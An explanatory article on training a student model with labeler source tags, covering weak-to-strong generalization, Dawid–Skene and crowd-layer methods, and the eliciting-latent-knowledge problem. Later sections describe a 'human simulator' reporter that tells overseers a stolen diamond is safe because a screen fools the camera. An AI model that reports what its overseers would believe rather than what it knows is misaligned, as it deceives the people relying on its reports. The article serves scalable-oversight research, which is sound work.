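# Training a student on who produced each label, and choosing the labeler at test time

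## The problem of copied mistakes and the idea of tagging the labeler

In supervised learning, a machine learning model, called the student, learns from examples that already have answers, called labels. The labeler is whoever or whatever produced the label, such as a doctor who grades a photograph of a retina, a paid worker who picks the better of two chatbot replies, a hand-written rule, or another model. During training, the student predicts a label for each input, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the given label, and an algorithm adjusts the student to reduce the loss.

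The loss rewards the student for matching the label, whether or not the label is true. When a labeler makes a mistake, the student lowers its loss by copying it, so it can end up predicting what its labelers would say even when that is false. One proposed remedy is to tell the student which labeler produced each training label. The student then learns to predict each labeler separately, and the user chooses at test time which labeler's answer to ask for. The user might choose the best labeler in the data or, more ambitiously, an ideal labeler who produced none of the labels.

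### Which mistakes a student copies

Training on many wrong labels can do surprisingly little harm. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) deliberately corrupted the labels in a standard collection of handwritten digits and trained a small neural network on them. The network misread 1.01% of the test images when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. This is mostly because the right digit can remain the most common label even when most labels are wrong. If 80% are wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other nine digits, each wrong digit gets about 9% of the labels and the right one keeps 20%. The errors also follow no pattern that the student could learn. Guan and colleagues note that their result holds "provided the teacher's errors are random". The difficulty arises when the errors do follow a pattern, because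 the student can learn it.

Real labelers make systematic mistakes. For example, a grader who confuses a certain kind of small hemorrhage with dust on the lens will do so whenever such an image comes up, and a student with enough examples can learn to make the same mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that when a model learns to answer questions from human labels, a single human mistake in the data is enough for training to favor a "human simulator", which reproduces human judgment, over a model that reports what it knows. If the data contain no mistakes, the two models have exactly the same loss.

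For most of the history of machine learning, copied mistakes mattered little because the student was worse than its labelers and the goal was to copy them faithfully. In *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh observes that supervised learning depends heavily on labelers being more capable than the model, which may not hold for future AI systems. When it doesn't, training penalizes a student for giving the right answer if its labeler disagrees, and gives it no advantage over copying the labeler if they agree. The labelers are also poorly placed to notice the copied mistakes, because they would have given the same answers themselves.

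However, a student does not always copy its labeler's mistakes. A labeler less capable than the student it trains is called a weak supervisor, and when a strong student outperforms its weak supervisor, the effect is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* after seeing the effect in language models, though they also expected that a student with unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly. A 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, *weak to strong generalization*, compares the student to a reader of a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. The post adds that imitating a weak model exactly may take a much stronger one, just as an emulator needs far better hardware than the old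 game console it imitates. By the same reasoning, a student that is capable enough relative to its labeler and has enough data should learn the labeler's mistakes as well.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, mathematically analyze a labeler and a student that are both linear models of the same kind, with the student trained to convergence on the labeler's outputs. The student beats its labeler when the number of labels falls within a range that they calculate. Below that range the student gets too little of the signal, and above it the student can pick up the labeler's noise. When the student has more features than the labeler, additional labels can also help under some conditions. They note that Busbridge and colleagues reported the harmful effect of too many labels in language models in 2025, which suggests that the effect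 is not limited to linear models.

Which errors a student copies from its labelers also depends on the student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a linear student copies the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. They construct two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is higher when the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction the student can represent. So a developer cannot tell how good the student will be from the labelers' accuracy alone.

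### The method in three steps

In ordinary training, a developer pools all labels and discards the information about where they came from. Here the developer keeps that information by attaching a source tag to each label. The tag is an input to the student that indicates which labeler, or which kind of labeler, produced the label. Each training example then has an input x, a source tag s and a label y. The tag can be a de-identified key rather than a name, which is enough to meet the assumption in *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario* (2012) that the learner has a record of who labeled which points.

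In the second step the student learns to predict the label from the input and the tag together. In symbols, it estimates p(y | x, s), the probability that labeler s gives answer y to input x. A pooled student, which sees no tags, can only estimate the mixture

p(y | x) = Σ p(s | x) · p(y | x, s),

where the sum runs over the labelers and p(s | x) is the share of the labels on such inputs that come from labeler s. The mixture is easy to compute from the separate predictions, but nobody can recover the separate predictions from the mixture.

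In the third step, at test time, the user supplies a new input and sets the tag, and the student answers as it predicts the source named by the tag would.

Researchers have built the tag in several ways. *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2024), on recognizing emotion, joins the input to a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a one in the labeler's position. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) gives each labeler a vector that the student learns during training, and adds a second vector that summarizes how the labeler tends to answer by averaging over the labels they gave to other examples. Guan and colleagues instead gave each of 31 doctors a separate output layer on top of one shared network. A tag can also be a description in ordinary words, included in a language model's prompt.

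The second step can fail even when the data has no visible fault, because the student may ignore the tag. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compares a language model that shares one set of trained parameters across all annotators, and identifies them only by an ID, with models that have separate parameters for each person. The shared model only weakly separated the annotators. The proposed explanation is that all annotators' labels update the same parameters, so the model may settle on an averaged policy and make little use of the ID, especially where the differences between people are subtle. A developer therefore has to check that the answers change with the tag before drawing conclusions from the answers under any particular tag.

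### Whose answer to ask for

The most modest use of the tag is to ask the student to answer as the best labeler seen in training would. This requires some way of knowing who that is. If that labeler has answered plenty of examples, training on their labels alone may work just as well. Often, though, each labeler has covered only a small part of the data. Most of the doctors in the work of Guan and colleagues, for example, had graded only a small fraction of the images. In that case, training on everyone's labels helps the shared network learn to read a retina, and the student needs the best doctor's scarcer labels only to learn how that doctor differs from the rest.

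A user can also ask for a blend, which averages the student's predictions for several labelers. With equal weights, unlimited data and equal contributions from every labeler, the blend matches the pooled student, so the argument for equal weights depends on data being limited. Guan and colleagues argue that a particular doctor's answer contains more information than the average of several doctors' answers, so training the network to predict each doctor separately constrains it more and should make it generalize better. The weights can also be unequal, to favor reliable labelers, and can in principle vary from one input to the next.

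Unlike the other two settings, the third has no examples in the training data. It uses an ideal-labeler tag, which stands for a labeler better than any in the data. An unused ID number would not work as this tag, because the student has never learned what that number means. The tag has to belong to a scale or language whose other values the student has seen, so that the student could work out what the new value means. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, a post on LessWrong, proposes using descriptions in words. Each training example carries a description of how its evaluator judges, and in deployment the developer substitutes a description of a better evaluator than any that was available. This relies on a hypothesis about how models generalize, which is that a capable model already has the knowledge needed to meet the higher standard and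 that the description will draw it out. Choosing the best labeler seen in training does not depend on this hypothesis, though it does require that the student has learned its labelers well.

### An example with 100 questions

Counts from an invented example show the limits of each setting. Three labelers, A, B and C, each answer the same 100 yes/no questions. For simplicity, assume that the student learns its training labels perfectly and that new questions follow the same proportions as these 100.

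| Number of questions | A | B and C | Majority | Perfect choice of labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | right | right | right | right |
| 25 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | 80 | 65 | 65 | 90 |

A student that answered every question correctly would match 210 of the 300 labels (80 of A's and 65 each of B's and C's). A pooled student that follows the majority matches 265, but only 65 of its answers are correct. Training scores a student by how many labels it matches, so the less accurate student scores much better.

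With source tags the student can match all 300 labels, and setting the tag to A gives 80 right answers instead of 65. The tag helps only on the 35 questions where A differs from B and C. On those questions, a pooled student minimizes its loss by putting a probability of two thirds on the answer B and C give, which still leaves a loss of about 0.92 bits per label. The tag reduces that loss to zero. On the other 65 questions all three labelers agree, so the tag doesn't help predict the label, and training doesn't push the student to make its answer depend on the tag.

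Blending does not help much in this case. B and C always agree, so they act as one labeler with two votes. The blend scores 65 if A has less than half of the total weight and 80 if A has more than half. Scoring 90 requires choosing A on the 25 questions that only A gets right and B or C on the 10 that A misses. The labels alone do not show which disputed questions A gets right, or even that A is the best labeler. Someone who judged the three by how often they agree with one another would rank A last. Clean labels, a small set known to be correct, can show that A is best, since A is right on 25 of the disputed questions and B and C are right on 10.

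A, B and C all give the same wrong answer to each of the last 10 questions. A mistake that every labeler in the training data makes on the same input is a shared error, and choosing a different labeler can't fix it, because setting the tag to any known labeler returns the same wrong answer. The labels also can't be used to detect the error. If the correct answers to those 10 questions were reversed, A, B and C would be right on all of them, but the labels would be the same. Li and Cai prove this more generally for numerical labels. Shifting the truth one way and every supervisor's error equally the other way leaves all the labels unchanged, so disagreement between supervisors never reveals the error they share. For an ideal-labeler tag to score above 90, the student has to get those answers from somewhere else, such as knowledge it acquired before it saw these labels, and the tag has to bring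 out that knowledge.

### Quality tags, and the evidence available

A related technique uses a quality tag, an input that gives the student a scorer's rating of each example, instead of a tag for the labeler. In the example above, A's wrong answers would get a low rating and A's right answers a high one, whereas a source tag is the same for all 100. Quality tags are more informative, but they require a scorer that can tell good answers from bad, and the scorer's mistakes then affect the student. A source tag requires only a record of who answered. With either kind of tag, the user's last step is to set it to the value that stands for the best behavior, possibly beyond any value in the training data. Results with quality tags are therefore evidence about whether students can extrapolate along a tag, but weaker evidence about whether a student can extrapolate from real labelers to an ideal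 one.

No published experiment appears to have trained a strong student on tagged labels from several weak supervisors and then set the tag to an ideal labeler absent from the training data. Several lines of research are related. Statistical theory covers what we can learn about the truth from knowing who produced each label. Studies of human annotators test the best-labeler and blend settings on tasks with a known right answer, and work on reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score outputs, tests whether knowing the rater helps. Experiments with language models cover both kinds of tag, and in games and control tasks researchers have asked a model for more skill than its training data contained. Other researchers subtract a weaker labeler's predictions from a stronger one's and push further in the direction of the difference, or train a strong student on several weak supervisors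 at once. Measurements of how often labelers err on the same questions help estimate how large the group of questions that the example sets at 10 would be in practice.

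## Statistical theory of what source tags reveal

A student trained with source tags learns what each labeler would answer. Depending on its design, it may also learn something about the right answer. In the direct design, the student predicts each labeler's answer straight from the input. In the hidden-truth design, it predicts a true answer that nobody has observed, and a separate part of the model turns that prediction into each labeler's answer.

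### Two designs for the student

The direct design estimates p(y | x, s), as in the three-step method of the previous section. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, describe human annotators similarly, as a probability distribution over possible replies to a query that can change over time because people tire. No part of a direct student represents the true label, so an ideal labeler is just another value of the tag, and the training data don't constrain what the student predicts for it.

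The hidden-truth design adds a variable z for the true answer. The student predicts z from the input, and a confusion matrix for each labeler converts z into that labeler's answer. If θ(s, k, l) is the probability that labeler s answers l when the truth is k, then

p(y = l | x, s) = Σₖ p(z = k | x) · θ(s, k, l).

For a labeler who recognizes 90% of the true yeses and 80% of the true noes, the matrix has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). An ideal labeler always reports the truth, so its matrix is the identity matrix. Putting that into the formula leaves p(z | x), the student's prediction of the truth. The user can therefore ask for an ideal labeler without inventing a tag that the student has never seen.

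The hidden-truth design gets this by making two further assumptions. The first is that one fixed matrix describes each labeler, so a labeler errs equally often on all inputs with the same true answer. A grader who mistakes one kind of hemorrhage for dust and reads everything else correctly violates this assumption, though a direct student could easily learn that grader's habits. The second assumption is that z is the truth. During training, z is whatever hidden variable best explains the labels, and it matches the truth only if the labelers' errors fit the model.

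### The Dawid–Skene model

The hidden-truth design goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* studies patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response is unavailable. Its model uses the prevalence π(k), the share of all items whose true answer is k, instead of an input x. The manual for the statistical language Stan presents the model in modern notation in *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*.

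Suppose for now that we know the prevalence and every confusion matrix. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible truth for item i, given the labels y(i, j) from labelers j:

p(z = k | labels) ∝ π(k) · Πⱼ θ(j, k, y(i, j)).

We can multiply the labelers' probabilities together only if their errors are independent given the truth. That is, once we know the right answer, learning that one labeler got it wrong must not change the probability that another did.

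Take three labelers who are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, whichever answer is true, and a question for which yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The first labeler says yes and the other two say no. The odds for yes are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 2.57,

which is a probability of 0.72. The model sides with the one good labeler against the majority. Over many questions, a majority vote of these three would be right 83% of the time, while the model would be right 90% of the time.

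That 90% is no better than the first labeler's accuracy alone, because the other two can never outvote the first. They only change the model's confidence, which rises to 0.97 when all three agree. A fourth labeler with 80% accuracy who also said no would cut the odds of yes to 0.64 and reverse the verdict. The estimated truth can therefore be more accurate than the best labeler only when the others together carry enough independent evidence to overrule that labeler on some questions.

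In practice the matrices are unknown, so expectation-maximization (EM) estimates them together with the truth by repeating two steps. The expectation step uses the current matrices and the formula above to compute the probability of each possible truth for every item. The maximization step re-estimates the matrices from those probabilities by counting. The new θ(j, k, l) is the number of items on which labeler j answered l, each weighted by its probability of truly being k, divided by the total weight of items that are truly k. The new prevalence is the average of the same probabilities. EM commonly starts by treating the majority answer as the truth.

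EM searches for the maximum-likelihood estimates, which are the values that make the observed labels most probable. Each round can only raise the likelihood, but EM may stop at a local peak, so it is less reliable than Dawid and Skene suggest when they call it "slow but sure". Chen, Zhou and Jordan point out that the likelihood's shape also makes it hard to prove how well EM performs, and they propose a two-stage algorithm in its place.

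### How agreement can reveal accuracy

It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without a single correct answer. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a short derivation for yes/no labels. Put each labeler's accuracy on a scale from −1 to +1 by defining a = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing scores 0. For any two labelers, let m be the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent given the truth, m is the product of their scores. Three labelers then give three equations in three unknowns:

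a₁a₂ = m₁₂, a₁a₃ = m₁₃, a₂a₃ = m₂₃.

The labelers in the example above have scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The first and second agree on 66% of questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%, so the three values of m are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. We can recover the first labeler's score from agreement alone by computing 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64 and taking the square root, which gives 0.8.

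The square root could also be −0.8. Three labelers who are wrong 90%, 70% and 60% of the time agree with each other exactly as often as three who are right at those rates, so the labels don't reveal which group produced them. Researchers choose the sign by making an assumption about the labelers' accuracy. *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision* (2019) assumes that labelers are right more than half the time. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (2018) shows that independent labelers need only be better than chance on average.

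The gain from using estimated accuracies instead of a majority vote depends on how many labels each item has. *Snorkel* (2017), which presents a system for combining hand-written labeling rules, shows that the gain is small when most items have only one or two labels, because the rules rarely conflict. The gain is also small when items have very many labels, because the majority is nearly always right. In five applications, the gain ranged from 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points.

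### Training the classifier and the labeler models together

Dawid and Skene's model only cleans up labels that already exist. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) extended it to train a classifier that can handle new inputs. It replaced the fixed prevalence with the prediction of a logistic regression, a simple classifier that passes a weighted sum of the input's features through an S-shaped curve. In the expectation step, the classifier's prediction counts as evidence alongside the labels. In the three-labeler example, a predicted 20% probability of yes would have the same effect as the fourth labeler who said no. In the maximization step, the classifier trains on the estimated truths, which are probabilities rather than yes/no labels.

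Raykar and colleagues tested their method on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms, using biopsy results as the truth. The labels came from five simulated radiologists, two experts and three novices. They scored each classifier by the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. The classifier scored 0.913 when trained with their method, 0.882 with majority-vote labels and 0.915 with the biopsy results. With labels from one expert and seven novices, their method scored 0.906 and the majority vote 0.884. Estimating the true labels first and then training the classifier did worse than doing both together (0.884 against 0.905).

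These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, since the simulated radiologists were designed to err independently. In a smaller test with four real radiologists and 75 lesions in breast MRI scans, the method scored 0.879, the majority vote 0.828 and the biopsy results 0.909. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their main assumptions is true in practice. Almost all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer, so their answers are correlated, and some radiologists are particularly good at certain kinds of lesion.

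Rodrigues and Pereira (2018), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, adapted the idea to neural networks. They first derived an EM version, but found it hard to choose how often to update the labelers' matrices. Updating too often leaves too little evidence for each update, and training the network fully between updates takes too long. Their alternative, the crowd layer, avoids EM. The network outputs a probability for each class as usual, and an extra layer multiplies these probabilities by a separate matrix of weights for each labeler to predict that labeler's answer. Ordinary training adjusts the network and the matrices together, and missing labels contribute nothing to the update. After training, the developer removes the extra layer and uses the network's output as the estimate of the truth, which plays the same role as asking for the ideal labeler.

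The training loss does not ensure that the network's output means what the developer wants. The network could swap "dog" and "cat" internally, and if every labeler's matrix swapped them back, the predicted labels would be just as good. Rodrigues and Pereira therefore start every matrix at the identity, which amounts to assuming at first that all labelers are right. They also found that the output began to lose its intended meaning when they gave each labeler more parameters than a single matrix.

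They compared the two designs in their experiments. Their direct student has the same design as Guan and colleagues' network for retinal images. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over repeated runs. Simulated labelers labeled the dog and cat photographs, and paid online workers with an average accuracy of 69% labeled the outdoor scenes.

| Training method | Dogs and cats | Outdoor scenes |
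|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote labels | 71.4 | 76.7 |
| Labels cleaned by Dawid–Skene | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| Direct student, predictions combined by vote | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| Hidden truth, trained by EM | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Hidden truth, crowd layer | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| Correct labels | 84.9 | 90.0 |

Keeping track of who gave each label helped in both designs. The crowd layer beat the direct student by only about one point, which is similar to the variation between runs, and on the outdoor scenes every method did much worse than training on correct labels. The designs differed more on a third task, predicting movie ratings from reviews. The crowd layer explained 39% of the variation in the true ratings, while the direct student explained 27%, less than training on the workers' average rating (31%). Rodrigues and Pereira attribute the direct student's weaker results on images to its inability to correct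 biases. For example, one of the simulated labelers called 80% of cats dogs. A direct student reproduces that bias and counts it as a vote, whereas a hidden-truth student can learn that "dog" from this labeler is very weak evidence of a dog.

### When labelers err together

The running example from the previous section breaks the independence assumption because B and C, each 65% accurate, always give the same answer. A, which is 80% accurate, agrees with them on 65 of the 100 questions. On the scale used by Fu and colleagues, m is 0.3 for A with B, 0.3 for A with C, and 1 for B with C. Solving the three equations gives A a score of 0.3 and B and C a score of 1 each. The estimated accuracies are therefore 65% for A and 100% for B and C.

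EM reaches the same result immediately if it starts from the majority vote. It treats B and C's answers as the truth, so it estimates that B and C make no mistakes, and later iterations change nothing. The student's estimate of the truth is then right on 65 questions, the same as a pooled student's and 15 fewer than A's. In this case the identity matrix, which was supposed to represent an ideal labeler, reproduces B's answers.

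More data of the same kind would not help, because this solution fits best. If half the true answers are yes and each labeler errs equally on yeses and noes, the three labels on a question take an average of 1.93 bits to encode under the wrong accuracies and 2.81 bits under the right ones. A model that assumes independence can account for B and C's perfect agreement only by treating both as perfectly accurate. With accuracies of 65% and independent errors, they would agree on about 55% of questions.

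*Snorkel* gives a more extreme case with ten labeling rules. Five always vote together and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence estimates the first group's accuracy at 100% and the second's at 50%. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) reports a similar effect on a real task, identifying diseases caused by chemicals. Adding more copies of a rule that voted at random raised the model's estimate of their accuracy.

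That paper also proposes looking for pairs of labelers who agree more than the model can explain and allowing for the connection between them. This stopped the random copies from outvoting the real rules. For A, B and C, though, even full knowledge of the connection is not enough. Treating B and C as one labeler leaves only one agreement rate from which to work out two accuracies. The labels fit equally well with A being 65% accurate and B perfect, A perfect and B 65% accurate, or anything in between that gives the same product of scores.

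A fourth labeler would help if its errors were unrelated to everyone else's. Suppose D is such a labeler and is right 75% of the time. Solving the equations for A, B and C still puts A at 65%, but solving them for A, B and D puts A at 89% and B at 69%. The contradiction shows that some labelers' errors are correlated. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses this idea to test groups of four classifiers, since different trios give conflicting accuracies when errors are strongly correlated. The test can reveal a conflict but not which trio's estimates are right. Here we can trust the estimates from A, B and D only because we stipulated that D is independent.

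Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare diagnostic tests without a perfect test to check them against. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that different tests often measure the same biological marker, and that all of them may work better on severe cases. Models that allow for such dependence can give substantially different accuracies for the same tests. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies on schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer tests, it is typically very difficult to tell from the data which of two forms of dependence is present. A developer with a handful of weak supervisors would be in the same position. Researchers are still working on the problem. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) evaluated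 another family of models, partly because the usual ones are difficult to implement.

The independent model can still be useful. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. The running example is an exception if the test we trust is A, but we would need some outside reason to pick A.

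### What a few clean labels add

Clean labels can supply that reason. If a developer had correct answers to 20 of the 100 questions, in the same proportions as the rest, A would be right on 16 of them and B and C on 13 each. Only the disputed questions distinguish the labelers, so collecting clean labels for those is more efficient. Correct answers to five disputed questions, drawn at random, would favor A about 86% of the time.

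Estimating the accuracies from the clean labels on the 20 checked questions alone gives the right ranking, with A at 80% and B and C at 65%. Fixing the truth on those questions and running EM on all 100 still gives the wrong ranking, with B and C at about 93% and A at about 68%. The 80 unchecked questions outweigh the 20 checked ones, and B and C's constant agreement on them still raises their estimated accuracy. Merging B and C into one labeler also fixes the ranking, because the unchecked questions then favor neither labeler and the clean labels favor A.

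Even with the right accuracies, counting B and C as independent distorts the result. When A disagrees with them, the formula gives A a 54% chance of being right, but A is right on 25 of those 35 questions, or 71%. Adding one more copy of B would push the formula's estimate for A below 50%. Developers who can't check many answers may learn as much from finding out how the labelers reached their answers, for example whether two models had the same training data.

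In the direct design, the developer can use clean labels to choose a value for the tag without any assumption about independence. The developer can also treat the clean labels as the work of one more labeler with its own tag. This gives the ideal-labeler tag some training examples, though perhaps very few.

Neither approach reaches 90, the score for choosing the right labeler on every question. With one fixed matrix per labeler, the model has to favor the same side in every dispute between A and the other two. Raykar and colleagues suggest letting each labeler's accuracy depend on the input, so that a model could trust A on some kinds of question and B on others, but they note that this adds many parameters. It also makes the true labels harder to identify. If accuracy can vary freely with the input, a model can treat B's answers as the truth and attribute every disagreement to A being weak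 on that subject. The clean labels would then have to cover every kind of question on which the labelers disagree, as well as some questions on which they all agree, because errors shared by every labeler don't cause disagreements.

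## What a student might do when asked for an ideal labeler

In the direct design, the student learns a rule for turning a tag and a question into an answer. Its answer under an ideal-labeler tag depends on which rule it learned, and at least two rules can fit the same tagged labels perfectly.

Under a truth-first rule, the student works out the right answer and then adds the mistakes the chosen labeler would make. An ideal labeler makes no mistakes, so the student gives the right answer. Under a better-human rule, the student predicts what a person with a certain amount of knowledge and care would conclude. For an ideal labeler, it assumes a person with as much of both as possible. The two rules give different answers only where such a person would still be wrong.

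In the running example of 100 questions, labelers A, B and C all get the last 10 wrong. Suppose a panel of experts with unlimited time would get the first 90 right and 6 of the last 10, and that the evidence on the remaining 4 would mislead any human. A student that followed either rule perfectly would score as follows.

| Rule | Training labels matched, of 300 | Agreement with the experts, of 100 | Right answers, of 100 |
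|---|---|---|---|
| Truth first | 300 | 96 | 100 |
| Better human | 300 | 100 | 96 |

The training labels can't distinguish the two students, and a developer who checked their answers against the experts' would pick the less accurate one.

### Why the tag might lead to the truth

A language model trained on much of the internet has seen the same facts explained by specialists, half remembered by students and garbled by people who didn't check them. Representing the facts separately from how well each writer knows them helps the model predict all of these writers. If the model does this, it may represent a source's reliability as something like a position on a scale, which can change without changing the facts. Tagged labels would teach the student where each labeler falls on that scale, and an ideal labeler would be at the most reliable end.

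The truth is also a simple endpoint as labelers get more accurate, because the facts alone describe a labeler who makes no mistakes. Describing any other labeler requires adding that labeler's particular mistakes, which can take countless forms.

When labels are pooled, human mistakes give a student that copies human judgment an advantage over a truth-first student. Tagging also removes this advantage, because the truth-first student can reproduce each mistake under the tag of the labeler who made it.

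To do that, however, the student has to predict the mistakes, and the easiest way to predict systematic mistakes may be to model how people judge. For example, a grader mistakes a hemorrhage for dust because the two look alike to a person. A student with such a model can answer for an ideal labeler by running the model with more knowledge, without a separate way of finding the truth. The labels that teach a student how sources vary may therefore also teach it the better-human rule.

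### The predictor and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues studied this problem for a student with one kind of labeler. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its predictor takes the start of a camera's video and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But a thief might steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place, and the predicted video would look just as good. The predictor can only get that video right by taking the screen into account, so the information that the video is misleading must be somewhere inside the predictor.

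To extract this information, the developer adds a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People write the training answers, but only for cases simple enough that they are sure what happened.

Training could produce either of two reporters. Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator converts the predictor's description into the person's by finding the diamond among the points and reporting which of the person's values fits its location.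 The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and computes what a person who saw them would conclude.

The person is right about every training case, so both reporters give the same answers there. When the screen goes up, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. According to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an Astral Codex Ten explainer for general readers, the outcome of such training depends on "inscrutable AI reasons" or a coin flip.

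The direct translator follows the truth-first rule, and the human simulator follows the better-human rule with the human's knowledge fixed at the labelers' level. A tagged student also gets data on how answers change from one labeler to the next, which might help it go beyond that level.

### Labelers who know more

Christiano and colleagues considered better labelers, and for each one they described a human simulator that improves to match. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the label. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label is right, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets a higher loss. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks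 all 100 would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

A more ambitious proposal is to use AI assistants to speed up science, so that the operator understands more physics. This would extend human understanding, though perhaps not far enough. Training a network may be a much easier way to find patterns than doing science that people can follow. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape.

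In the January and February after the report came out, its publisher, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a group of proposals very close to the ideal-labeler tag, though not among the prize-winning strategies. In these proposals, H(n) stands for the judgments of the nth labeler in a series of increasingly careful labelers that eventually reaches the truth. The developer trains on H(1) to H(N) and hopes that the student generalizes to the truth, or to H(K) for some enormous K.

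Without tags, the student might instead learn H(M), a labeler somewhat better than any in the data. If H(M) is simpler and faster to compute than the truth, nothing in training favors the truth, and H(M) may still overlook some kinds of tampering. Tagging each label with n prevents this failure. A student that gave H(M)'s answers under every tag would not reproduce H(1)'s mistakes, so it would lower its loss by learning how the answers change with n.

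The center objects to the tagged version because the simplest way to learn it is probably to model how the training data came about for each value of n. Such a model may behave badly when n has a value that could never have appeared in the data, or one that is most likely an accident. If every labeler had a care score from 1 to 10, for example, a score of 1,000 would look like a typing error, and the student might predict the labels that tend to accompany typing errors rather than the truth or a better human's judgment.

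A simulator of a smarter human would therefore pass any check that compares its answers with labels from people up to that level, and could still answer wrongly where no human could tell. The Alignment Research Center sets that level very high by giving the simulated human help from AI systems that people trained with help from earlier AI systems, and so on to the limit of the process. The center acknowledges that such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might answer every question correctly, but it thinks that showing either would take a new argument.

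These counterexamples show that an ideal-labeler tag isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often a real student would learn the better-human rule. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one coherent situation in which it fails.

The developer could also try to find training examples for the ideal-labeler tag in simulated worlds, where the true answers are available. The center doubts that anyone can build simulations realistic and varied enough. If the student also trains on real cases, it might learn to report the truth in simulations and copy human judgment everywhere else.

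### Which rule is simpler

When both rules match the labels, which one the student learns depends on what else training favors, such as simple or fast computations. Simplicity seems at first to favor the direct translator, because converting each concept in the question is simpler than modeling what people believe and how they reason, as the human simulator must.

The size of the conversion, however, depends on how differently the student and the human describe the world. Let w be the state of the world in the student's terms and h the same state in human terms. The direct translator answers from

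h = c(w),

where c is the conversion. The human simulator first works out what a person would observe, o(w), and then answers from

p(h | o(w)),

the person's beliefs about h after that observation. The human simulator never needs c. Suppose the student describes a room in terms of physical fields and the question is how many people are in it. The conversion has to build atoms out of fields, then molecules, solid objects and finally people, and each level makes c longer. The person's way of getting from a video to a headcount stays the same length however strange the student's description is. A tagged student also has to learn something like p(h | o(w)) for the labelers in its data anyway, so for that student c may be purely an extra cost.

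Christiano and colleagues found favoring fast computations more promising. The predictor has already inferred what happened, and the direct translator can reuse that work, while the human simulator has to reason from the video again. This advantage disappears if the human reasoning is easy on the training questions, or if the predictor is so large that even looking up the answer takes a long time. They left open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions could make the direct translator reliably faster.

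Much therefore depends on how different the student's concepts are from people's. A language model that learned mostly from human writing may well represent a diamond much as people do, in which case c would be short. Christiano and colleagues accepted that language models might mostly use human concepts, but thought that models could become harder to understand as they overtook people. If they are right, current models and everyday questions are easier tests of the ideal-labeler tag, and success there may not carry over to students that know much more than their labelers.

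### A request that only an AI could meet

An ideal-labeler tag might also lead the student to predict the answers of another AI system. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, given its prompt. Naming a source in the prompt changes the prediction. When they gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, it wrote the opening of a report presenting a supposed solution. This is more an illustration than an experiment, since there is only one sample from each prompt, and they note that nobody can tell from it whether the model was making its best attempt at a solution.

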